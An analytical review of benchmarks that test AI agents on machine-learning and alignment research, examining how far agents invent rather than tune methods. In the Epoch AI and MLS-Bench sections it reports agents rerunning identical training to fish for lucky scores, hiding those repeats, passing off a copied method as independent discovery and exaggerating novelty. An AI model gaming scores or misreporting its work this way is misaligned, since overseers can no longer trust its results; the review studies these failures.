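The actual rise was 0.102, so the changing mix accounts for about 55% of it. This calculation assumes that submissions of each kind score the same at every level of effort, and that changing the algorithm causes the whole 0.100 gap between the groups.

The same assumptions give a predicted score for each level of effort. At the lowest level, it is 0.08 × 0.226 + 0.92 × 0.126 = 0.134. The actual means below come from the published scores.

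| Effort | Changed learning (%) | Predicted mean | Actual mean | Attempts with no usable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.134 | 0.094 | 6 of 30 |
| Low | 39 | 0.165 | 0.151 | 6 of 50 |
| Medium | 33 | 0.159 | 0.160 | 3 of 50 |
| High | 49 | 0.175 | 0.195 | 2 of 50 |
| Extra high | 65 | 0.191 | 0.163 | 1 of 50 |
| Maximum | 64 | 0.190 | 0.196 | 1 of 60 |

The largest error is at the lowest effort level, where a fifth of the attempts produced no usable model and scored zero. Without such attempts at the lowest and highest levels, the rise is 0.081 instead of 0.102, so about a fifth of the benefit of effort came from agents producing a usable model more often. The lowest level also had at most 30 submissions, so the reported 8.0% can only mean 2 out of 25. All the submissions at that level came from the three GPT-5.6 models because the Claude models had no equivalent setting.

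Within the GPT-5.6 family, the median number of tests an agent ran in its four hours rose from 4 to 16. More testing would help an agent choose a good learning rate as well as a good loss, which breaks the assumption that the group means stay fixed.

The 0.100 gap probably overstates the effect of changing the learning algorithm. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models changed it more often and would probably have scored higher anyway. Model strength can't explain the whole gap, because for four of the five models, the submissions that changed the algorithm scored higher than the same model's other submissions.

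Differences between tasks are harder to rule out as an explanation for the score gap between submissions that changed the learning procedure and those that didn't. The average score was 0.09 on supervised fine-tuning, where hardly any submission beat the baseline, and 0.33 on pruning, where nearly all did. If agents changed the learning procedure more often on tasks that were easier to improve, the gap partly reflects how easy those tasks were. When Chi and colleagues repeated their comparison without Sokoban, the gap shrank from 0.100 to 0.054. If the shares of 8% and 64% stay the same without that task, the predicted rise becomes 0.030, compared with an actual rise of 0.075.

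The link also isn't consistent across effort levels. Between high and extra high effort, the share of submissions that changed the learning algorithm rose by 16 percentage points, while the mean score fell. Sokoban accounts for the whole fall, since one perfect result there adds 0.018 to an effort level's mean score. Claude Opus 5 did best at medium effort.

A randomised experiment in which some agents are told not to change the learning algorithm could settle the question. Until then, the results suggest that the best scores required changes to how the model learns, at least on Sokoban, but they don't show that such changes add 0.1 points in general.

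### AutoRSE and 4,425 experiments on recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which products, videos or other items to show each person. Tian and colleagues gave agents six such systems to improve. Three generate recommendations and the other three predict whether somebody will click on an item or like it. Each agent had 12 hours on one H200 processor and could not use the internet or see its test score. If it stopped early, it was told to continue.

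The study tested seven agents, each combining one of three language models with one of three scaffolds, and ran each agent three times per task. The average score beat the baseline in 35 of the 42 agent-task pairs, and the average relative improvement was 16.1%.

DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the three language models, then divided the run logs into 4,425 experiments and assigned each to one category:

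| Category | Share of experiments (%) |
|---|---|
| Ensembling | 59.0 |
| Hyperparameter tuning | 26.2 |
| Training strategy | 6.6 |
| Features | 4.2 |
| Architecture | 3.1 |
| Objective function | 1.0 |

Tian and colleagues call the first three categories engineering and the other three algorithmic innovation, which makes innovation 8.3% of the total. This is far below the 46% in AI4AI-Bench, but Tian and colleagues count single experiments, including failed ones, while Chi and colleagues count finished submissions that contain at least one change to the learning algorithm. If each submission kept seven changes, each with an independent 8.3% chance of being algorithmic, 45% of submissions would contain at least one algorithmic change (1 − 0.917⁷).

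AI4AI-Bench and AutoRSE also use different rules. AI4AI-Bench counts switching to a different optimiser as a change to learning, while AutoRSE lists it under training strategy. AutoRSE does count adding a standard attention layer as innovation, because it classes the layer as architecture.

Tian and colleagues also attribute most of the gains to tuning, training strategies and ensembling, but their percentages measure how often each kind of change appears, not how much it improved results. An agent can average saved predictions in several ways without training anything, whereas a new architecture needs a full training run, so ensembling could make up most of the count without contributing most of the improvement. The agents also made most of their gains in the first six hours but kept experimenting for another six.

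A category with few experiments can still produce a large gain. In one example, a system that predicts a shopper's next purchase, a new learning-rate schedule raised the validation score by 3.4%. Adding product information, which the baseline had not used, raised it by 6.6%. The second change belongs to a category with only 4.2% of the experiments, although using product information is not a new idea in recommender systems.

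### Scoring novelty from 0 to 4

Tian and colleagues also rated how far each final program departed from the baseline:

- **0, routine:** at most small changes to hyperparameters
- **1, combinational:** a rearrangement of the baseline's own parts
- **2, exploratory:** added standard components, such as a schedule or an ensemble
- **3, hybrid:** the baseline's parts combined with new mechanisms
- **4, transformational:** substantial changes to the representations, the learning objective or the task itself

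The average was 2.42, so the typical program added standard components. The judge received the code changes, the final command and the agent's summary, but not the test score. Its instructions were to rate departure from the baseline rather than originality in the literature, so a published method could earn a 3 or a 4. Tian and colleagues say they averaged ratings from three language model judges, but they name only DeepSeek V4 Flash. All three ratings may therefore come from that model, which three of the seven agents also used.

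The scale comes from *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026), which compared it with human judgement. Three people rated 300 attempts at Kaggle tasks, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.724 (a measure of agreement that, like kappa, is 1 when agreement is perfect). GPT-5's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.73, and those of an older DeepSeek model at 0.70. But the raters judged whether an attempt differed from the agent's earlier attempts in the same run. Tian and colleagues reworded the levels and compared final programs with a baseline, so the earlier check offers only limited support for their scores.

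### What a correlation of 0.79 can hide

Tian and colleagues averaged each agent's novelty scores and relative gains on each task over the three runs. The correlation between the two averages was 0.79, which they take as evidence that algorithmic innovation is the key to larger gains.

A correlation like this can come entirely from differences between tasks. Suppose two agents gain 2% and 1% on one task, with novelty scores of 2.0 and 2.2. On another task they gain 60% and 50%, with novelty scores of 3.0 and 3.2. The more novel program gains less on each task, yet the correlation over the four points is 0.95.

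The tasks in AutoRSE differ nearly this much. On TIGER, a system that generates recommendations, the baseline score was 0.033 out of 1, and GPT-5.5 almost doubled it. On WuKong, which predicts people's responses to films, the baseline was already 0.9645, so even a perfect program could gain only 3.7%. Tian and colleagues publish separate novelty scores for one agent, DeepSeek V4 Flash running in Claude Code. Its average novelty scores on the six tasks have a correlation of 0.81 with its gains. Since the agent is the same on every task, differences between tasks are enough to produce a correlation as high as the published one.

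Grouping the results by agent reverses the relationship. GPT-5.5 in Codex used 2.7% of its experiments for algorithmic changes and gained 24.2% on average, while Claude Opus 4.8 in Terminus-2 used 16% and gained 1.4%. Across all seven agents, the share of experiments used this way has a correlation of −0.91 with average gain. Like the positive correlation, this one does not show how algorithmic work affects scores, because the agents also differ in model and scaffold, and the share describes what they tried rather than what they submitted.

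Comparisons within a task avoid this problem. Bhushan and colleagues measured how novelty and performance changed from each attempt to the next in ten Kaggle competitions. For three agents, the correlations between the two changes were between −0.03 and 0.06, so a more novel attempt was no more likely to improve the score. Zhang and colleagues also found a near-zero correlation between innovation ratings and performance on MLRC-Bench. However, a new approach may need several rounds of tuning before it improves the score, and comparing consecutive attempts would miss that.

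Bhushan and colleagues also compared agents' programs with 877 to 3,747 public notebooks per competition. GPT-5's programs averaged 1.42 for novelty, compared with 0.74 for human-written notebooks that reached gold-medal standard after the competition ended. However, only 21% of GPT-5's runs won any medal. Programs written for a different competition scored 2.39, because a program that solves the wrong problem also counts as novel, so novelty scores need to be considered together with performance.

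### Supplying the ideas

Tian and colleagues came closer to a causal test by giving DeepSeek V4 Flash in Claude Code a library of ideas from research papers and winning competition entries. Scores rose by an average of 14.2% over the agent's normal results, and novelty rose from 2.41 to 3.17. Asking the agent to propose eight ideas of its own and pursue two or three helped much less.

Larger increases in novelty didn't reliably come with larger improvements in score. On RankMixer, a system for predicting clicks, novelty rose by 0.89, tied for the largest increase, but the score rose by only 0.25%. On TIGER, novelty rose less, by 0.67, but the score rose by 41%. In one run, the agent added a processing stage to its recommender and the score fell from 0.0801 to 0.0789, though the difference could be due to chance.

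Tian and colleagues conclude that generating ideas, rather than writing code, is the main bottleneck. The claim about coding is well supported, since the agent could implement many of the ideas it was given. This is a clear advance on GPT-4o, which struggled to use human ideas on MLRC-Bench. But the ideas came from published work and included training tricks as well as algorithms. As in Jin and colleagues' experiment with advice from Kaggle winners, the agent benefited from known methods that it hadn't used on its own. Lyu and colleagues also found that agents tune more easily than they invent methods, but AutoRSE's agent improved without having to do much of either.

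## Tests that rule out tuning or withhold the known method

Chi and colleagues sorted submissions after the agents had finished, when tuning, longer training and changes to the algorithm were already mixed together. Researchers can also block the easier ways to raise the score before the agent starts, or hide a method that people recently invented and see whether the agent finds one as good. In both kinds of test, agents have mostly fallen short of the best human methods. They did better on alignment training, where they could build on published techniques and try many versions with few resources. AI can still invent some algorithms. In October and November 2026, it found new ones for two old problems in theoretical computer science.

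### How MLS-Bench blocks the easier routes

In each of the 140 tasks in MLS-Bench (May 2026), the agent has to improve one component. Lyu and colleagues give it the full code of at least three strong human methods for that component, including the best one they could reproduce, so recalling a published method is unlikely to be enough to win. The agents in the main experiment had no web search.

Lyu and colleagues limit the size of the model as well as the batch size and the number of passes over the data. The evaluator counts the trainable parameters and rejects any submission that exceeds the task's limit.

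The agent can edit only the code for the component under study. The researchers made this editable area just wide enough to hold every established strong method. They then reimplemented each method within it and kept the task only if the methods reproduced their published results. This shows that the area is wide enough for known methods, but a new method might need a change outside it, which the agent couldn't make.

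Every submission also has to work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or models of different sizes. To save computation, some tasks use smaller models than the original research did. For those tasks, Lyu and colleagues required the known methods to rank in the same order as in the published results.

These rules limit tuning, but agents can still tune settings that belong to the method itself, such as the learning-rate schedule in an optimiser task. However, each agent in the main experiment had at most 20 actions and three tests, far fewer than the roughly 290 trials TPE had on autoresearch.

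### Scores against the best human methods

On each metric, the worst human method gets 0 and the best gets 50. If the metric has a maximum *M*, as accuracy does, a result *x* scores

100 × [(*x* − *w*) / (*M* − *w*)]^*γ*, where *γ* = log 0.5 / log[(*b* − *w*) / (*M* − *w*)]

and *w* and *b* are the results of the worst and best human methods. If those methods reach accuracies of 60% and 90%, *γ* is 2.41, so an agent would score 32 for an accuracy of 85% and 72 for 95%.

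The score for a task is the geometric mean of the scores in its settings, so failing in any one setting lowers it more than an ordinary average would. Scores of 60, 60 and 5 have an ordinary average of 42 but a geometric mean of 26.

An agent that matched the best human result in every setting would score 50. The best single human method averages 42.6, because a method that wins in one setting often loses to another method elsewhere. An agent could therefore beat that average just by combining known methods well.

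None of the five agents did so overall. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9, GPT-5.4 27.8, DeepSeek-V3.2 26.3 and Qwen 3.6 Plus 23.2. The results by area were closer in places:

| Area | Best human method | Best of the five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation and theory | 41.3 | 50.1 (Claude) |
| Robotics | 41.7 | 45.6 (Claude) |
| Deep learning | 41.3 | 44.8 (Gemini) |
| Language models | 43.7 | 43.8 (Gemini) |
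| Systems and efficiency | 45.6 | 41.9 (Claude) |
| Structured and causal reasoning | 47.6 | 39.9 (Claude) |
| Trustworthy learning | 45.6 | 39.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Classical and adaptive learning | 41.3 | 36.6 (Claude) |
| Time series | 42.8 | 34.7 (Gemini) |
| AI for science | 43.3 | 34.4 (Gemini) |
| Vision and generation | 41.3 | 34.4 (Gemini) |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.2 | 28.2 (Claude) |

Picking the best agent in each area makes the agents look better than they are. The agent beat the human score in six of the 60 combinations of agent and area. Three of the six were in optimisation and theory, where GPT-5.4 (45.4) and Gemini (42.9) also beat the human score. Gemini's lead of 0.1 on language models is too small to be meaningful.

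Each agent's final submission scored 7 to 8 points higher than its first test. Some of that gain may come from fixing bugs and adjusting settings rather than from better ideas, but the gain did carry over to unfamiliar conditions. Lyu and colleagues marked one setting in each task as unlike the others, and for most models the gap between that setting and the rest narrowed by the final submission.

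### Asking for invention or for engineering

Lyu and colleagues tested whether agents are better at tuning than at inventing by comparing a prompt that asked for scientific innovation with one that asked for engineering optimisation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same with either prompt, while the other models did better with the engineering prompt, especially after several rounds.

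The paper's abstract extends this to current agents in general, saying that "engineering-style tuning" is easier for them than inventing methods. The experiment supports that claim only for the weaker models, and the paper's own summary of the experiment applies it only to them.

The scores of the two strongest models, Claude and Gemini, may have been stable because the models are as good at inventing as at tuning, or because they did much the same work whichever prompt they received. The second explanation is plausible for Claude, because the experts who read its submissions found that it preferred careful tuning to rewriting the architecture even when the task called for a new method.

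The researchers also tested two of their restrictions. On four computer vision and reinforcement learning tasks, they removed the limit on model size. Average scores didn't consistently rise, but some agents submitted larger models, and a few of these beat the best human method. In a benchmark without a size limit, those submissions would have looked like successful inventions. This suggests that size can explain some individual high scores in such benchmarks, though not necessarily the average.

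Letting the agents edit more of the code didn't help either. They often changed parts unrelated to the task, which introduced errors and lowered their scores. The original limit on what they could edit therefore doesn't seem to have held them back.

On nine tasks, Lyu and colleagues tried giving agents web search, detailed derivations from the papers behind the human methods, or background from textbooks. The gains were generally modest, and another round of ordinary revision could help as much, so a lack of information was not the obstacle either. Jin and colleagues and Tian and colleagues, by contrast, obtained large gains by supplying published ideas. A likely reason for the difference is that their agents had left good known methods unused, whereas MLS-Bench agents are shown the best known methods from the start.

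### How closely submissions resembled the human methods

Lyu and colleagues measured how much code each submission shared with each human method. They used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of code fragments two programs have in common by the number of distinct fragments in both. From the similarities *sᵢ* and the human methods' scores *βᵢ*, they calculated

*q* = Σ *sᵢβᵢ* / Σ *sᵢ*

For example, suppose a submission has a similarity of 0.6 to a method that scored 50 and 0.2 to one that scored 10. Then *q* is (0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 10) / 0.8, or 40. A high *q* means the submission mostly resembles the better methods.

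Submissions with a higher *q* tended to score higher. The trend was significant for all models together and for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek and Qwen individually, but not for Claude or Gemini. Lyu and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more likely to imitate strong methods than to explore new ones.

That reading is reasonable, but shared code is a crude measure of originality because changing a single line can replace a learning rule. A program can also look quite different from all the supplied methods and still copy another method from the literature.

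The experts who read the agents' work found few new components apart from recombined baselines, and the agents usually gave no reason why these components should help. GPT-5.4 proposed the most unusual structures but tended to exaggerate their novelty. Gemini attempted the boldest changes, usually without a clear hypothesis. DeepSeek and Qwen mostly searched over hyperparameters and presented the result as a new method.

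In one published example, the task was to speed up attention on an H100 processor. Attention is the operation by which a language model relates the words in a text to each other. The agents could see code modelled on two versions of FlashAttention, a well-known fast implementation. Claude reproduced the structure of the second version correctly and added a long list of block sizes and other settings for the program to try automatically. The experts judged the result a well-tuned program of a familiar type. Gemini also built on the second version, but loaded data in a way that can use special memory hardware in the H100. The experts found this the most interesting attempt. Qwen's program gave correct results but no meaningful speed-up.

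Agents can still tune under these restrictions. For example, Claude had only three tests, but the program it submitted could compare many settings on its own each time it ran.

The experts were among the paper's authors, and they selected the printed examples. The paper doesn't report what fraction of submissions contained something new, so "rare" can't be compared numerically with the 46% of submissions in AI4AI-Bench that changed the learning procedure.

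### Newer models on a smaller set of tasks

The five agents in the main comparison are now several generations old. Kimi (2026) published results for newer models on MLS-Bench-Lite, a subset of 30 tasks, when it released its own model, K3, in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 49.9, Kimi K3 48.3, GPT-5.6 Sol 46.2, Claude Opus 4.8 42.8, GLM-5.2 40.4 and GPT-5.5 35.5.

The 49.9 shouldn't be compared with the human score of 42.6, because the human score covers all 140 tasks and the 49.9 covers only the 30 that Lyu and colleagues chose to be challenging. Kimi gives no human score for those 30. Kimi also ran the models in three different scaffolds and doesn't state how many tests each model could make.

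Still, a model that equals the best human result on every metric scores 50, whichever tasks are in the set, so an average of 49.9 suggests that the newest models have closed much of the gap, at least with the scaffolds and limits that Kimi used. But they may have done this by combining and tuning the supplied methods more skilfully, and nobody seems to have published an expert review of these newer submissions.

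### Hiding a published method

In MLS-Bench, the agent sees the best known method and has to find a better one. *ResearchGym* (February 2026) removes the best known method instead. Its developers took five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025 and deleted each paper's new method from its code repository, but kept the data, the weaker baselines and the grading scripts. To confirm that the remaining code still worked, they put the method back and checked that it came close to the published scores. They also checked by hand that the starting files contained no hints.

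An agent with GPT-5 tried each task three times, with 12 to 24 hours per attempt on a single GPU. One of its 15 attempts succeeded, improving on the baseline score by 11.5%. That run, on a task about explaining a model's predictions from time series, was also the one that surpassed the published method.

The rules did not stop the agent from tuning the baselines, so its 14 failures suggest that tuning offered few easy gains, or that the agent tuned badly. Poor project management may have mattered more than either. The agent completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average, and its scores stopped improving after about nine hours. The developers say it persisted with weak hypotheses, misjudged its time and struggled to run several experiments at once. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

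*InnovatorBench*, a set of 20 research tasks on language models, also found that agents did better at writing code than at fragile tasks involving algorithms. (Its developers named their software ResearchGym too, but it is a different system.)

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more expensive test with newer models, which the research group Epoch AI ran in October 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that improves a language model after it has learned from general text. They started from a strong baseline and had no internet access. The target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

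On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the changes the task allowed, that figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

According to Owen and Bye, Sol apparently got even the 15% by copying earlier methods it could access, not by developing a new algorithm. Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

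Although the techniques had little effect, the write-ups also described each one in detail and barely mentioned the existing work behind it. Anyone counting new algorithms from the agents' descriptions would have wrongly counted two. An automated judge that reads only an agent's summary could easily make the same mistake.

Both tests compare agents with successful research, namely SDPO and the five papers in ResearchGym. The researchers behind that work, like others in their fields, presumably had other ideas that failed and were never published. An agent that can't match a successful method in a few attempts may therefore still do as well as an ordinary research project. Epoch AI's result also rests on a single target method, so the percentages could be very different for another paper.

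### When the model already knows the answer

Hiding a method works only while it is new to the model. By the time Epoch AI finished its report, two newer models had come out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. SDPO was a standard component for them, so the test no longer measured whether they could invent something like it.

GPT-6 Astra scored higher than every other model, using a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO when it described its method, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Without the run log, its submission could have passed for an independent discovery. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. It then presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty.

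These runs are still useful as a test of implementation. Neither newer model matched the published result, and Fable 5 also fell short in a separate trial when the researchers gave it the paper's text. If an agent can't get the full gain from a method it knows, a lack of ideas can't be the only obstacle. Tian and colleagues concluded that generating ideas was the main bottleneck, but they had given their agent many ideas to choose from, so it could drop the ones that proved difficult, while Epoch AI's agents had to make one particular method work.

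Researchers therefore have to keep finding new papers for tests that withhold the known method. ResearchGym's papers date from 2025, and a model trained in 2026 may well know all five solutions. A test that shows the agent the best known method, as Lyu and colleagues' does, stays useful longer because remembering that method gives no advantage. But once someone publishes a better method, later models can learn and submit it, and the benchmark will count this as a win over the human baseline unless its maintainers add the new method.

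### Agents that beat researchers' ideas

The strongest evidence in the agents' favour comes from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), in small open models. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of the literature, shared their code and results, and trained the small model for about half an hour with each method they tried.

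For each of ten behaviours, the agents tried to improve results on several public benchmarks at once without reducing the model's general abilities. In every case, the winning method also improved results on a further benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that the researchers tested on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, worked too.

Twenty-eight researchers with AI safety experience spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

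Chen and colleagues caution against reading this as a direct contest. The agents could test and revise their methods, but the researchers had to submit theirs untested. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both improved the benchmarks and preserved the model's other abilities, which could easily happen to a sound idea that nobody had debugged. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Luck could have helped the researchers much less, because they submitted only about four ideas per behaviour and Chen and colleagues averaged each idea's score over three training runs.

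The agents' methods were mostly variations on known techniques. To reduce sycophancy, 98% of proposals trained the model on better answers it had generated itself, an approach based on a 2023 paper. To reduce power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and most of these used an established version called DPO. To prevent jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), the agents combined safety training with a published way of editing the model's internal representation of refusal. These figures cover all proposals, not just the winners, but since 98% of the sycophancy proposals took the same approach, the winning one very probably did too.

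The search also looks more like refinement than invention, because the variety of methods stayed flat or fell slightly while scores kept rising. On sycophancy, the agents achieved 29.4% of the possible improvement with the literature survey and 20.7% without it, though Chen and colleagues ran each version only once. However, tuning doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement. When they restricted either the training objective or the data in one run, the objective mattered more.

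A language model rated the human ideas about as novel as the agents' winning methods. The human ideas scored 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power-seeking, and the winning methods scored 39 and 42. When Chen and colleagues had agents discard any proposal that the model rated too familiar, the winners' scores rose to 64 and 66. These more novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. In a separate test with simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. With only two cases and mixed results, it isn't clear that agents should be asked for more novel methods.

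Chen and colleagues also report that an agent produced a valuable result without inventing an algorithm. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and allowed it to create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets.

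### Proofs and training experiments

AI has invented algorithms outside machine learning, including for 3-SAT, the logic problem for which MLGym's agents wrote rules of thumb. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables *n*. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. Lance Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a proof that a computer had checked line by line, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (2026) presented its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm without human input.

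The notation 2^o(n) means that the number of steps eventually falls below 2^(*cn*) for every positive constant *c*, however small. For example, 2^√*n* has this property. With 10,000 variables, it equals 2¹⁰⁰, while 2^(0.1*n*) equals 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices and runs in linear time, meaning the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had wondered for decades whether such an algorithm existed. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They checked, simplified and explained those ideas.

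These are clearly new algorithms, and far more important than any in the machine learning benchmarks. One reason for the difference may be how an agent finds out whether an idea works. A proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it, and submitting a wrong proof 150 times doesn't make it any more likely to pass. Training scores are noisy, so a useless method with a 5% chance of looking like an improvement in any one run has a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵⁰) of doing so at least once in 150 runs. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

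A proof that an algorithm takes linear time also holds for all networks, whereas a training experiment supports a method only for the models, data and scale that the researchers tried. Lyu and colleagues check their smaller experiments by confirming that known methods keep their published order, but this can't guarantee that a new method will keep its place at full size. A proof settles only the question it addresses, however, so the 3-SAT result doesn't establish that the new algorithm would beat ordinary solvers on formulas of the size that MLGym uses. Finding that out would take experiments.

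A full set of training runs for one MLS-Bench task takes an average of about five hours on an H100. Lyu and colleagues argue that machine learning research differs from problems with quick checks because researchers must draw conclusions from a few experiments that each take a lot of computation. They tested how well agents do this on five tasks about training language models. Normally an agent could train a model with 345 million parameters three times. In the test, it could instead divide the computation for the first two runs among smaller experiments, with models as small as 51 million parameters. That would be enough for 13 runs of the smallest model, with the same amount of text per run. Most agents did worse when given this option. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of the computation set aside for smaller experiments.

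*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly argues that, across the evidence as a whole, agents have made progress mainly on tasks where success is easy to verify. The alignment study fits this pattern, since each idea could be scored with half an hour of training and a set of benchmarks.

Quick tests aren't enough, though. Lyu and colleagues let Gemini 3.1 Pro make many more attempts at six MLS-Bench tasks that run quickly. Its best score often rose on the simpler tasks but soon levelled off, and on a harder deep learning task it stayed below the best human method. When an evolutionary search was given results for only two of a task's three settings, its scores held steady or rose on those two but fell on the hidden one, so more attempts had mainly improved the fit to the visible tests.

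The models also differ in age. Those in the main MLS-Bench comparison all came out by May 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, the model behind the spanning tree algorithm. The contrast between theory and machine learning could therefore be partly due to the newer model being more capable. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to test the same recent model on both an open theoretical problem and a training problem whose best solution nobody has published.
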